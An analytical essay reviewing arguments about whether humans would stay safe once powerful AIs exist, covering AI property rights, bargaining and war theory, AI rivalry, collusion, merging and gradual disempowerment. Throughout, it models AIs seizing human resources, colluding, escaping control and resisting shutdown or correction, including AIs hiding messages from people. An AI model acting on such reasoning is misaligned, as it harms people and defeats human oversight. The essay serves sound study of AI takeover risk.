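Salib and Goldstein designed their argument for moderately powerful AIs, which might defeat humanity but would risk serious losses. They write that granting AIs rights would not save humanity if the first candidates could already win with almost no losses.

They think this would take an extremely powerful AI, and that even a superintelligence might not be powerful enough. It would need weapons that devastate people, leave the world's resources intact, and act too quickly for people to destroy anything in revenge. That may be hard for the first AI to outperform humans, but it seems much easier for a population of superintelligences that already runs the factories, the power stations and the army. Many of those AIs wouldn't need exotic weapons to cut off people's supplies.

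AIs with rights could also use their earnings to become stronger. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. It might have to keep records of how it used its computing power. If it broke the rules, it could lose money or the right to make certain contracts. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI become uncontrollable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

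Legal duties on AIs could protect people while human officials can still check what the AIs are doing and fine them. After superintelligence, other AIs would probably have to do most of the checking, so the duties would protect people only if those AIs had their own reasons to enforce them.

Another suggestion is for people to keep the ability to do damage, perhaps by building a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked. Losing those chips would hurt AIs badly and people only modestly.

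### What people could bargain for

Threats of this kind matter because it is puzzling that wars happen at all. Wars destroy things, so both sides would be better off agreeing on the likely result in advance and skipping the fighting. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that an explanation of war must show why a country that expects to gain by fighting couldn't get a better deal without it. An imbalance of power doesn't explain this, because the weaker side can offer more to avoid war.

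The peaceful deals are easy to calculate, using a payoff from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Let p be the chance that AIs win a war and c the share of resources that the war destroys. AIs expect p(1 − c) from fighting, and humans expect (1 − p)(1 − c). Both sides prefer peace if humans receive a share between

(1 − p)(1 − c) and 1 − p(1 − c)

These limits always differ by c, the amount that peace saves. The first two rows below are the even fight and the one-sided fight from the discussion of trade.

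| Chance that AIs win | Resources destroyed | Least humans would accept | Most AIs would leave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% | 1.99% |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |

No matter how one-sided the fight would be, both sides would prefer some deal to war. How they bargain determines where the human share falls between the two limits. In the simplest version of Powell's game, one side makes a single offer and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In the second row, humans would get 0.99% if AIs made the offer and 1.99% if humans made it.

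A tiny share could still be enough to live on. Imagine a conflict over the Sun's entire output in which people were sure to lose but could destroy a billionth of it. They could in principle bargain for all the light that reaches Earth, which is less than half a billionth of the total. Even an AI with no feelings about people would have a selfish reason to agree, because it would lose less by agreeing than by fighting.

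But keeping that deal would require people to remain dangerous, and AIs might have to spend resources guarding against them forever. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if permanently deterring an enemy takes more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose AIs in the second row had to use 2% of their resources every year to protect their chip factories from people. After also giving people the least they would accept, AIs would have about 97% left. They would fight, because fighting would leave them with 98% on average. A threat meant to prevent an attack could therefore provoke one if it is hard to guard against.

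### Promises that the stronger side could break

Fearon thinks private information is one of the two main reasons why rational opponents miss a peaceful deal. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and can get a better deal by bluffing. This is why Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs broad privacy rights, because those rights would make it harder for people to judge how strong the AIs were.

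More information doesn't always bring peace, though. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British became surer what kind of opponent they faced and more willing to fight him.

The other reason is a commitment problem. A deal might benefit both sides, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can stop it from doing so. Suppose humans and AIs are evenly matched this year, as in the first row of the table, and the second row applies from next year on. Assume also that both sides care equally about each of the next 50 years.

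If humans fight now, they can expect 40% of what the world produces in each of the next 50 years, or 20 years' worth in total. AIs could offer them 45% forever, which would be better for both sides. But next year AIs could expect 98% from a war, so they would have no reason to let humans keep more than 2%. AIs can therefore credibly offer at most everything produced this year and about 2% a year after that, which totals less than two years' worth. Humans would do better to attack now, even with a 50% chance of losing everything.

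Powell finds that a large, rapid shift in power is the common cause of several kinds of war. A slower shift is easier to handle because each year's concessions have to make up only for that year's loss of strength. A fast takeoff would be an extreme case of a large, rapid shift. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, partly because a sudden jump in AI power would make people less likely to honour the AIs' other rights.

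Trade gives the rising side more to lose by breaking a deal, but only if that side still wants what the weaker side sells. Otherwise the weaker side can keep only what it can defend, so the argument that trade avoids the problem by making both sides better off doesn't always hold. On this view, a deed that people signed while they were strong would give them very little protection after power shifted to AIs, unless AIs had some other reason to respect it.

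### A rule that AIs keep for one another

Guive Assadi suggests in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that AIs who owned property would respect human property to keep their own safe. If a group of AIs robbed humans, every AI would have to worry that it might be next. AIs would also have less to buy, because others would work and invest less if they expected to lose what they earned.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 American states could change the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war over it. Some people in those states care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the states hold back mainly because nobody in the country would feel their property was safe afterwards. He also points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without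 compensation and seized crops from peasants. Economic activity collapsed, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years. The civil war was also doing great damage, so the loss of property rights can't explain the whole collapse.

Assadi's argument is meant to work even if people have nothing to sell and live entirely on what they own, which is his main disagreement with Salib and Goldstein. It also doesn't require AIs to like people or share their values. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world, but if it couldn't win a revolution alone, it would have to weigh the paperclips it might gain by revolting against those it might lose.

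He adds that if AIs could keep their wages, companies would have to train AIs that wanted to repay the money spent on training them. This would give companies another commercial reason to make AIs that share human goals. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, take the AIs' goals as given.

In Assadi's account, property is secure because everyone expects everyone else to respect it. The argument therefore fails if AIs could switch to a rule that suited them better, and he considers three such rules.

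| Alternative rule | When AIs might adopt it | Why Assadi doubts they would |
|---|---|---|
| Only one superintelligence owns property | It has outgrown everyone else and needs no economy but its own | He expects AIs to gain power gradually |
| Only those with superhuman skill at coordination own property | They can act together so well that they don't need property rights to settle disputes | He expects secrets and broken promises to remain a problem for AIs |
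| Only AIs own property | They see "AIs against humans" as the natural dividing line | He expects alliances that include both humans and AIs, and later rival groups of AIs |

Assadi doubts the first rule because he puts the chance of an explosion in AI progress at 5–10%. Such an explosion could in theory happen through a rapid feedback loop in which AIs write better AI software. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether that happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress explodes if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below. On noisy evidence, Assadi thinks there is about a 50% chance that r has recently been above 1 for AI. His forecast for an explosion is lower because recent progress also used growing supplies of chips and data, which couldn't expand quickly enough during one. Other people would choose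 very different numbers. He also accepts that an AI that could kill everyone by itself and build advanced nanotechnology in three days would have no practical reason not to steal everything.

On the second rule, he points out that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man's property is safe. But both are subject to the same legal system, and neither controls it. The comparison would be closer if Amazon and a few similar companies also ran the courts and the police. Whether AIs could act together well enough to do this is a separate question.

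The third rule seems the most serious problem. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that AIs are more likely to unite against people who deny them rights. But AIs could stop recognising human property without an uprising. Their restraint would depend on whether they expected to feel less secure afterwards. People in Ohio can easily imagine being in Alaskans' position, but a superintelligence might be sure that it would never be human, and so might see a rule against human ownership as no threat to itself.

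The best reason for AIs to protect human property is probably that they could later lose their own in the same way. An AI that helped dispossess the weakest owners could become one of the weakest once others had built better AIs, so it would have a reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong rob the outdated. That reason is weaker for an AI that can keep upgrading itself, or that doesn't mind being replaced as long as its successor has the same goals.

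AIs might also harm people without breaking any property law. A reader of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs would pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy it at the market price. The reader added that hyperinflation could wipe out people's savings.

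Neither policy would give AIs much reason to fear for their factories. A rule that everyone must pay for their oxygen treats AIs and humans equally, so it meets Hanson's condition that both live under the same law. Property would protect people only if it included claims to breathable air, sunlight and a bearable climate, which nobody owns today. Savings would also be safer as land or shares than as a fixed sum of money.

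### Growing richer while owning less

Suppose AIs respect all these claims and nobody cheats. Beren Millidge argues in a blog essay that people would still lose control of the economy, even if they owned all its capital at the start. He compares them to Europe's landowning aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who held most of the wealth, ran the government and were well placed to fund the new industries, which needed enormous investment. Within 100 to 200 years, the aristocrats had little or no influence. In many countries this happened peacefully.

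One reason was that the important kind of capital changed. A family that owned good farmland did not automatically own any steel mills. Millidge expects superintelligence to create new kinds of capital too, perhaps including ownership of minds, and the people who own today's assets may not own the new kinds.

Buying a small piece of everything may not protect people, because most growth in an economic revolution comes from new firms, and outsiders find it hard to invest in all of them. Even now nobody can buy a share of every technology start-up. Some of the most successful firms need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the ownership.

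Investors also can't capture all the value of what they do fund. A medieval landlord knew roughly how much a field would produce, so he could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. He would not have known what a factory on the same land could earn, so a factory owner could pay an ordinary rent and keep the difference. Similarly, independent AIs would understand their own businesses better than human investors did. Millidge thinks the AIs would keep some of the gains, which they could then reinvest.

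Small losses of ownership would add up. If human owners kept 99% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they would go from owning everything to owning about half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value. If people kept only half of their share each round, they would own less than 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth would shorten the rounds, so these losses would happen sooner.

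A shrinking share of wealth doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. Suppose people begin with 90% of all wealth and AIs with 10%, and that, after spending, human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 30%.

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 147 | 138 | 52% |
| 20 | 239 | 1,900 | 11% |
| 30 | 389 | 26,200 | 1.5% |

The human share falls below half soon after the tenth year and to about 11% after twenty years. By then people are 2.65 times as rich as at the start. Millidge expects a similar outcome, in which nearly everyone might live in great abundance while the human share of the economy approaches zero. He thinks governments might keep distributing some of the surplus to people who no longer work.

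But people's share of wealth matters for anything in fixed supply. In the table, total wealth grows about 21-fold in twenty years. If land remained a constant fraction of all wealth, its price would rise by the same factor, and people's wealth would buy only about an eighth as much land as before. They could have wonderful medicine and entertainment but be unable to afford somewhere to grow food. People who already owned farmland could keep it, provided taxes didn't rise with its price. Millidge mentions the danger that AIs will price people out of energy and other essential resources, and thinks people's long-term survival depends on how fiercely AIs compete and how far their needs overlap with ours.

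People might lose control of companies before they lose ownership of them. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders, who own small pieces of many firms and can usually prevent only the worst abuses. If the managers were AIs that thought faster than people and ran businesses no person understood, people might own most of the stock and still have little say in what the companies did. They might not even be able to tell whether they were getting a fair share of the profits.

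Millidge concludes that people who want to keep control must prevent populations of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. This is almost the opposite of what Assadi recommends. Owning property would give AIs a stake in the law and more reason to defend other people's property, but wealth could then pass to them, and they would begin to outgrow the people whose property the law protects.

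## Whether several rival superintelligences would be safer than one

A single dominant AI would have no use for a shared law, so people who hope that law will protect them usually also hope for several rival AIs. These rivals might protect people by stopping one another from seizing everything, or by competing for what people produce. But they might also agree to rob people, or wreck the planet while fighting each other.

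### The case for rivals

In the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann argue against trying to build one all-powerful AI with the right values, because people have never agreed on what those values are. They would rather bring AIs into the arrangement that already lets people with clashing goals live together, in which people get what they want from each other by asking or paying. An AI that is small compared with the rest of the world depends on others' work, so it benefits from keeping this arrangement going. Its final goals then matter less, because even an AI that seeks ever more resources does little harm if it can get them only from willing sellers.

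Their example is the US Constitution. Its designers didn't assume that officials would be good, so they gave each office only the power its job required and set the offices against one another. They accepted slower government in return for a lower risk of tyranny.

Miller and colleagues also think the mere prospect of a single dominant AI is dangerous. A country that believes another's AI will soon be able to take over the world has a reason to attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons, even if the belief is false. If no project's AI looks likely to take over, no country has this reason to attack.

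The weakness of relying on voluntary dealing is that it lasts only where there is nothing to gain by force. Rivals will respect anyone who is dangerous to rob or whom others would defend, but people might have neither protection. Miller and colleagues blame humanity's cruelty to animals on the lack of rules for dealings between species. But people have had rules for dealing with each other for thousands of years, and those rules made cattle into property, so a law against stealing a cow protects its owner and does little for the cow. They reply that people, unlike cows, can help write the rules before the stronger party arrives.

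### AIs that report on one another

The science-fiction writer David Brin makes a more specific proposal in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He thinks people usually imagine AIs as the property of a few giant institutions, as programs that spread copies of themselves everywhere, or as one machine that runs the world. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and in a blog post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he wrote that all of them can only lead to disaster. (Foresight Institute credits the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* with an earlier vision of many great minds that keep one another in check.)

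Brin wants separate, identifiable AIs of roughly equal strength. Every AI above a certain level of ability would keep an identifying core, which he calls a "Soul Kernel", in one specific piece of hardware, though most of its work could happen elsewhere. Anyone could query the core to check whom they were dealing with, and could refuse to do business with an AI that had none. The AIs would compete for rewards, such as extra memory or processing power, by exposing one another's misdeeds. Brin expects that only AIs will be fast enough to catch other AIs cheating, so this competition could keep working after human regulators had fallen far behind. He admits he doesn't know whether it will work.

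Independent informers would be hard to silence. Suppose ten AIs know of a plan to poison a river, and each has an 80% chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But if they are copies of one model, or would all benefit from the plan, they may all decide the same way, which would raise that chance to 80%. Brin's proposal therefore needs many AIs that differ from one another.

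Someone also has to reward the informers. While people own the computers, they can offer memory and processing power. Once AIs own them, AIs will decide which reports earn a reward, and they might reward reports of stolen electricity but not of poisoned people. Brin hopes AIs will see that accountability is in their own interest, and it may be, but only accountability for what they do to each other.

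### AIs that live off people

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight and tries to get as many resources as it can. Its argument doesn't depend on any AI caring about justice. In its example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

Thompson begins with a government that can still punish the AI. The AI buys the zinc if punishing a theft would leave people better off than ignoring it, because the threat of punishment is then believable. He next supposes the AI has become too strong to punish and considers three situations.

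In the first, people can flee to the territory of a rival AI and take part of their mining capacity with them. The local AI can steal everything or it can skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. Let S be what it gets in a year by stealing everything, T what it gets by skimming, and s what it gets each year after people have left, with S > T > s. Let δ be the value today of one unit that arrives a year later. Stealing is worth

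S + δs/(1 − δ)

and skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ). The AI therefore skims if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what it gains this year by stealing, and the left side is the discounted value of the output it loses afterwards.

Suppose people produce 100 units of zinc a year. The AI can skim 60 each year, or it can steal all 100 once, after which people leave and it gets only 20 a year. Skimming is at least as good for the AI if its discount factor, δ, is at least 40/80 = 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 600 units and stealing 280. The AI needs far less patience here than in Salib and Goldstein's model of trade, because a year of skimming brings in more than half of what stealing would that year.

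People keep 40 units a year in this example, whereas under a working government the AI would have paid for whatever it took. They stay because moving would leave them with less, say 30. The threat to leave works only if the rival would take less than everything. Thompson suggests that the rival might need less zinc, be kinder or be better at stealing. People also have to survive the first theft and have something they can take with them, which is easier for a programmer than for a farmer.

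In Thompson's second situation, nobody can leave, because one AI rules everywhere or because the AIs have agreed not to compete. The AI can still take everything or only a share, which he now calls taxation. If it takes everything, people have little reason to mine more zinc, so its income falls in later years, just as it did when people fled. The condition for restraint is the same, so with the same numbers the AI taxes people if δ is at least 0.5.

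Thompson takes this idea from the economists Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire. Olson compared roving bandits, who strip a village because someone else will rob it next week anyway, with a bandit who settles down and keeps the other robbers out. The settled bandit has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' work, since he gets a share of whatever they produce. Suppose they would produce 100 units if he took nothing, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. At a rate of 80% they produce 20 units and he gets 16. He does best at 50%, when they produce 50 and he gets 25. He will also pay for a road, but only if it adds at least two units of output for each unit he spends, because he receives only half the gain, so he leaves many roads unbuilt that his subjects would have wanted.

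A ruler like this might even limit its own power. Thompson suggests that an AI could commit to a fixed tax schedule, or to due process before it takes anything, if that would lead people to produce enough extra zinc. He expects superintelligences to be patient, since software with backups has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near future, because a powerful AI of that kind would be more likely to plunder.

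The AI could also enslave people. Thompson argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, health care and education whenever these raised output enough, and would gain nothing from pointless cruelty. But this argument also implies that the AI would have no reason to feed people who were too old to work.

In the third situation, the AI expects only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same mine. If people have already dug up a lot of zinc, it will steal it. So they dig only what they need for themselves, and offer to produce more if the AI pays first. Let E be the value to the AI of the zinc it would buy, I the value of ignoring people and getting resources elsewhere, and β the value now of one unit that arrives at the time of delivery. The AI pays in advance if

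β ≥ I/E

If E is 50 and I is 40, β has to be at least 0.8 for the AI to pay. With β at 0.9, the purchase is worth 45 today, so the AI pays. With β at 0.7, it is worth only 35, so the AI doesn't pay and leaves people to live on what little they produce.

Thompson based this model on Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa. The model leaves out two things a superintelligence might do. The superintelligence could take back its payment after the zinc arrived, so people should ask for something they can use up at once, such as a vaccination. It could also threaten to hurt people unless they started digging.

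The three situations compare as follows for people in these examples.

| Situation | If the AI is patient enough | If it is too impatient |
|---|---|---|
| People can flee to a rival | They keep 40 units a year | They lose everything once, then keep 30 a year elsewhere |
| One AI rules and nobody can leave | They keep 40 units a year, or fewer | They lose nearly everything every year |
| The AI has one chance to take | It pays them in advance | They produce only enough to live on |

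Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse from each situation to the next, but his formal payoffs don't support this for the third. The claim is plausible for the first two, because a ruler without rivals has to leave people only enough to keep them working. In the third, people whom the AI pays in advance get the highest payoff in the model, the same as under a government that could protect them. Even those it ignores do better than people under an impatient monopolist.

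### If the AI can do without people

All three of Thompson's models depend on people producing something the AI wants. If people produce nothing for an AI, it loses nothing when they flee, and it can't tax them or buy from them on credit. Thompson relies on comparative advantage here, but that leaves open whether human work would be worth more to an AI than the land and energy people use.

Now suppose the AI in the example could clear people off the land and build a robot mine that costs 300 units and yields 80 units every year from the start. With δ at 0.9, the mine is worth 500 after the building cost and taxing people is worth 600, so the AI keeps the people. With δ at 0.95, the mine is worth 1,300 and taxing people is worth 1,200, so it replaces them. Patience protects people from an AI that can't replace them, but it makes an AI that can replace them more willing to pay for the machines.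 Trade on credit fails in a similar way. As the AI finds better sources of zinc, I rises, and once I is greater than E, paying people isn't worth it however patient the AI is.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would have more reason to find the money the more harm it did. But a strong reason to pay wouldn't guarantee that people had anything to pay with. A bribe might also teach the AI that threatening people is profitable.

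He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. This result is useful for a period when AIs are stronger than people but still need them. After that, even a perfectly patient AI could take everything.

### Agreements among AIs

The simplest agreement that AIs could make at people's expense is to divide territory among themselves. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes one in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid fighting over the land, including the land where people live, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. They agree to this without trusting one another, and each fortifies its sector in case of a later war.

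Suppose three AIs each own 33% of the world's resources and people own the remaining 1%. If the AIs seized the human share and split it equally, each would gain a third of a percentage point. If the seizure started a war among them that destroyed a tenth of each AI's resources, each would lose 3.3 points. The seizure would then be worth the risk only if they thought the chance of war was below about 10%. A recognised border, or some practice at settling disputes, could easily bring the chance that low.

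AIs might go further and merge. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in *trade or merge?* (2008) that AIs might find this much more attractive than companies do. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers to serve the owners. Two AIs could instead create a third AI to act for both. They might build it where both could watch, and hand over their resources a little at a time so that neither could gain much by cheating partway through.

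In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai used this idea to challenge Hanson's hope that people could retire under the robots' own law. AIs that had combined their goals wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people would have no shared law to rely on.

A merger wouldn't always be bad for people, because the new AI would inherit some of what each member wanted. If ten AIs merged and one of them cared about people, it could make sparing the Earth a condition of joining. The other nine might agree, since they would give up little. But Dai points out that the AIs people would most want in a merger, those that let people shut them down or change them, seemingly can't merge with AIs that don't allow this. The least obedient AIs might therefore be the ones that merge, and they could then outcompete the rest.

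Assadi gives several reasons to doubt that AIs would coordinate perfectly. Private information and commitment problems, the obstacles Fearon found in human bargaining, don't come from stupidity, so more intelligence won't necessarily remove them. Some people expect AIs to overcome them by showing each other their source code. Miller and colleagues cite research by Critch and others suggesting that programs able to prove things about each other's code might cooperate where we would normally expect betrayal. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and are more like brains than like formally checkable programs.

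He also considers "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. One party could secretly leave a back door in the design, and a less capable party might not know how to look for one.

These are good reasons to expect some failures, but some of them are about AIs built like today's. A superintelligence might design a successor that others could check more easily. More importantly, AIs don't need perfect coordination to harm people. Human states have drawn borders through other people's land without ever coordinating perfectly. Miller and colleagues point out that AI systems can already exchange messages that people don't notice. Assadi himself thinks seizure is more likely if a sharply separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly encounters human society, and less likely if many kinds of AI grow up inside organisations that also include people.

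Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* goes much further than Assadi and argues that even a single AI couldn't stay united. It would need parts with different jobs, and these would start to compete for resources, as armies, agencies and cities do within a state. Without an outside enemy to hold it together, it would split into factions and lose its original goals. Thompson cites a related argument by the economist Joshua Gans, in which a paperclip-making AI doesn't try to seize everything because it might not be able to control the other AIs it would need to do so.

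The comparison with states is weaker than it looks, because the people who run an army and a city have separate lives and careers to protect, and copies of one AI might not. The essay also appeals to theorems such as Gödel's, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself, but an AI could stay united for a very long time without proving that it would. Even if the essay is right, people would gain little, because it predicts endless struggle among the AIs in a future that may be "incompatible with natural humanity".

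### When rivals fight

AIs that can't agree may fight, and the fighting could kill people even if no AI is targeting them. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one, but they accept that persistent conflict could make several more dangerous than one, with humanity as a "civilian casualty". Christiano had the same worry about conflict.

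A war could start without anyone wanting one. Critch imagines two countries whose AI systems each watch the other country's weapons and automatically answer any attack with full force. One system malfunctions, reports an attack that never happened, and sets off a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the decision but follow standing orders to retaliate, and the result is the same. Better detectors would make the accident less likely, but the accident also depends on both countries having chosen to deter each other by threatening retaliation.

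Rivalry can also undo the patience that Thompson's models depend on. An AI with a δ of 0.95 would normally skim 60 units a year. But if it has a 50% chance each year of losing its territory to another AI, next year's zinc is worth only half as much to it, and its effective δ falls to 0.475. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so it strips the territory now. Rivalry therefore endangers people when AIs compete to conquer the places where people live, even though it helps them when AIs compete to attract them.

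### Competition that crowds people out

Critch's main concern is what he calls a "production web", a network of automated companies that needs nothing from outside. It can form without the AIs attacking people or plotting against them. In his scenario, competing companies adopt software that manages staff and makes business decisions. Those that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other and eventually form the web.

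People benefit at first. Goods are very cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and it is hard to bring a case against them while consumers are better off. Countries with strict rules either relax them or fall behind countries without them. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals don't include human survival, their lives depend on the companies' facilities, which are also too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

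In one version of Critch's story, software replaces managers first. In another it replaces engineers first, and in a third the banks automate to keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whichever company produces faster. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI wouldn't be enough. He wants AIs that care strongly about human survival, less competitive pressure, and better ways for companies to cooperate.

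Critch's story seems to need AIs that were already somewhat misaligned. An AI that really served its company's human shareholders wouldn't let them run out of air. The shareholders would be willing to pay for farmland and clean water, and their AIs could negotiate a treaty to protect both. Critch does say that the AIs' true objectives came from training that rewarded productive business practices. But a board might also loosen its control by choice. If checking each decision with people made a company slow, its directors could tell the AI to stop asking, even though every board would prefer that all of them slowed down together.

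How dangerous this is depends on how much a company gives up by looking after people. Suppose companies reinvest their profits and grow by 50% a year, but one spends 2% of its profits on keeping its land and water fit for humans. It grows by 49% a year and takes about a century to fall to half the size of a rival that started at the same size. If it has to spend 20% of its profits, it grows by 40% a year and falls to half the rival's size in about ten years. The cost of supporting people might be tiny in the long run, but it might be significant early in an industrial race, when cooling factories properly could mean building far fewer of them.

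Bostrom has warned that unrestrained evolution among advanced minds could go on producing complex and intelligent beings while gradually eliminating every kind that people care about. A single dominant power could prevent this by changing which behaviour gets rewarded. That power could be an AI, a world government or even an effective shared moral code. This is the best argument for preferring one power to many. An AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive can act on it if it has no rivals, but may not be able to in a close race.

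Competition doesn't eliminate every kind of concern for people, however. An AI that wants humans to flourish in a thousand years has the same reasons to save and expand now as an AI that wants paperclips, so it could stay competitive. But its expansion could leave people alive today without the farmland they need.

### When several AIs would be safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start from a thought experiment in which each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values. Even with ten AIs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, provided their values are independent. If companies all train their AIs in much the same way, the AIs may have the same fault, and the chance could be close to 10%.

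Other AIs also have to survive long enough to matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time: L, by which the second AI lags behind the first; A, which the first needs to prepare an attack; and D, which the second needs to prepare a defence. The first AI ends up alone if

A < L + D

If the second AI is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, an attack that takes 6 days to prepare will succeed. If it is 15 days behind and the attack takes 30 days, its defence will be ready 12 days before the attack. How long each AI takes to reach this level of ability doesn't matter if both take equally long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think there is a good case that attacks will take less time to prepare than defences, partly because an attacker in cyberspace needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. Several superintelligences can therefore coexist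 only if the race between them is close, and even that may not be enough.

An AI that wanted to defend people could deter the others without being stronger than all of them combined. Suppose ten equal AIs own 99% of everything and people own 1%. If nine of the AIs divided the human share, each would gain about a tenth of a percentage point. The tenth could deter them by threatening to destroy a full percentage point of what each owns, if they believed it would risk its own destruction to do so. People's small share makes them easier to protect, because nobody gains much by robbing them. An AI might also defend people without caring about them, to protect its customers or keep a dangerous neighbour from expanding, though an AI with only these motives might accept a share of what was taken instead.

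Collusion is harder to prevent because people also need the AIs to cooperate with each other. If the AIs can't make agreements, they are likely to ruin the Earth by fighting over it. But the same ability that lets them agree on borders and pollution limits could also let them agree to take what people own. Their agreements would help people only if at least one AI insisted on including people in the terms.

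## Whether governments and markets would still serve people they do not depend on

People could also lose out without AIs robbing them, alone or together. Suppose every AI does roughly what its owner asks. Companies use AIs because they cost less than staff, governments use them because they make fewer mistakes than officials, and people spend their evenings with them because they are good company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many choices like these could add up to a permanent loss of human control that nobody wanted.

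Arguments of this kind often conflate three losses. People lose influence if they can no longer change what governments and companies do. They lose income if they can no longer afford what they used to buy, and they lose their lives if they starve or are poisoned. One loss doesn't necessarily lead to the next. A deposed king with a pension has lost his influence but still has an income, and a subsistence farmer may live to eighty with very little influence or income.

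### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues say people control institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly, because institutions depend on them. They think AI would weaken both kinds of control in the economy, the state and culture.

Companies pay wages because they need workers, and factories make shoes and refrigerators because workers spend their wages on them. If AIs do the work, households have less to spend, and more orders come from other companies and governments. Factories might then make cooling equipment for data centres instead of refrigerators. Kulveit and colleagues call the result relative disempowerment if people stay prosperous while their share of economic power shrinks, and absolute disempowerment if people struggle to meet basic needs.

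A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. This gives people some power even under a dictatorship, because a general can't put down a revolt if his soldiers refuse to shoot. A government with automated offices and weapons, and with revenue from AI companies, could ignore a general strike. Elections might continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely more and more on AIs to recommend, write and interpret laws.

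Culture has depended on people in a more basic way, because ideas that ruined the people who held them tended not to last. A movement that told its followers to stop farming, for example, would soon lose them to starvation. AIs could keep producing and spreading such ideas however badly people fared.

Today people can often use one kind of power to make up for losing another. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for higher taxes on their former employers, and citizens whose government ignores them can stop work. Kulveit and colleagues think this would fail if people were losing power everywhere at once. Companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby against the taxes, while AI-made entertainment persuaded voters that the taxes were unfair. But people would start with all the votes and nearly all the wealth, and if they acted early enough, they could use the votes to protect the wealth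 and keep the losses from spreading.

### Whether AI would work like oil

Drago and Laine (2025) compare future AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten whoever holds power. A government funded by income tax gains from building schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax, while a government funded by oil needs only enough workers to get the oil to a port. Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to have the same effect as oil revenue. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to fund the schools.

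Oil states have turned out very differently. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each took in just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed very poor. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong to claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

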